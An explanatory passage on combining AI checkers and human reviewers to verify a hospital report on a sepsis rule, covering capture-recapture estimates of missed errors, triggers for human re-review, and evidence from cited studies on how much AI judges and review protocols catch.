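The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look at different things. If the AI checker had concentrated on the code and the person on the recommendation, they might both have found only four of the same errors, and the formula would give a total of 90. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. Both reviewers should therefore check the same part with the same instructions. Only errors that somebody has confirmed should count.

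Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested this method on software documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, comparing its estimates with the known number of defects in real inspections. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. Even so, in El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, an estimate from two reviewers led to better decisions than never inspecting a document again. The hospital can reasonably reread a part if the estimate is high, but a low estimate isn't a reason to stop.

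### When to send a part back to a person

The hospital should decide before the review what will send a part back to a person, even if the AI checker has accepted it:

- The report or the checker calls a key step standard. The statistician then writes out the missing argument, as she did for the 84 per cent.
- The checker didn't open a source, perhaps because it was behind a paywall. The doctor gets a copy, or the consultant removes the claim.
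- The question has changed. If the report compares the new score with an older score instead of with the nurses' judgement, a board member decides whether it is still useful.
- Two checkers disagree. A person reads the passage before seeing either explanation.
- A conclusion depends on weighing harms. The board takes over, even if both checkers agree.

The first three triggers are aimed at failures that experts have found in AI-written proofs and AI reviews. However, none of these protocols measured how many errors such triggers would catch or how much reading they would add.

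Evidence suggests that disagreement between AI checkers is a weak trigger for human review by itself. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges to decide whether a review had found each planted error. Split or uncertain verdicts, 34.9 per cent of cases, went to an AI judge with the full paper, but this reversed only 2.7 per cent of all verdicts. A person might have reversed more. But a rule based on disagreement or uncertainty cannot catch an error that all the checkers confidently accept, so the hospital also needs the random sample.

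*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a fuller protocol for choosing test tasks for AI agents. One senior or two junior reviewers examine each task, using the same criteria as an AI auditor, and can escalate uncertain cases. A panel of three senior reviewers then chooses 100 tasks, and at least two senior reviewers examine each of those again. It is sensible to have a second person check a junior reviewer's work, but the researchers don't report how much the reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the extra readings added.

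The hospital's board receives the corrected figure of 70 per cent and the number of extra blood tests. Suppose the rule would find 40 more patients with sepsis a year and require 6,000 more tests. An AI checker can confirm both numbers and calculate that the rule requires 150 extra tests for each extra patient found. The board must then decide whether finding those patients is worth the needles, the nurses' time and the slower results for everyone else.
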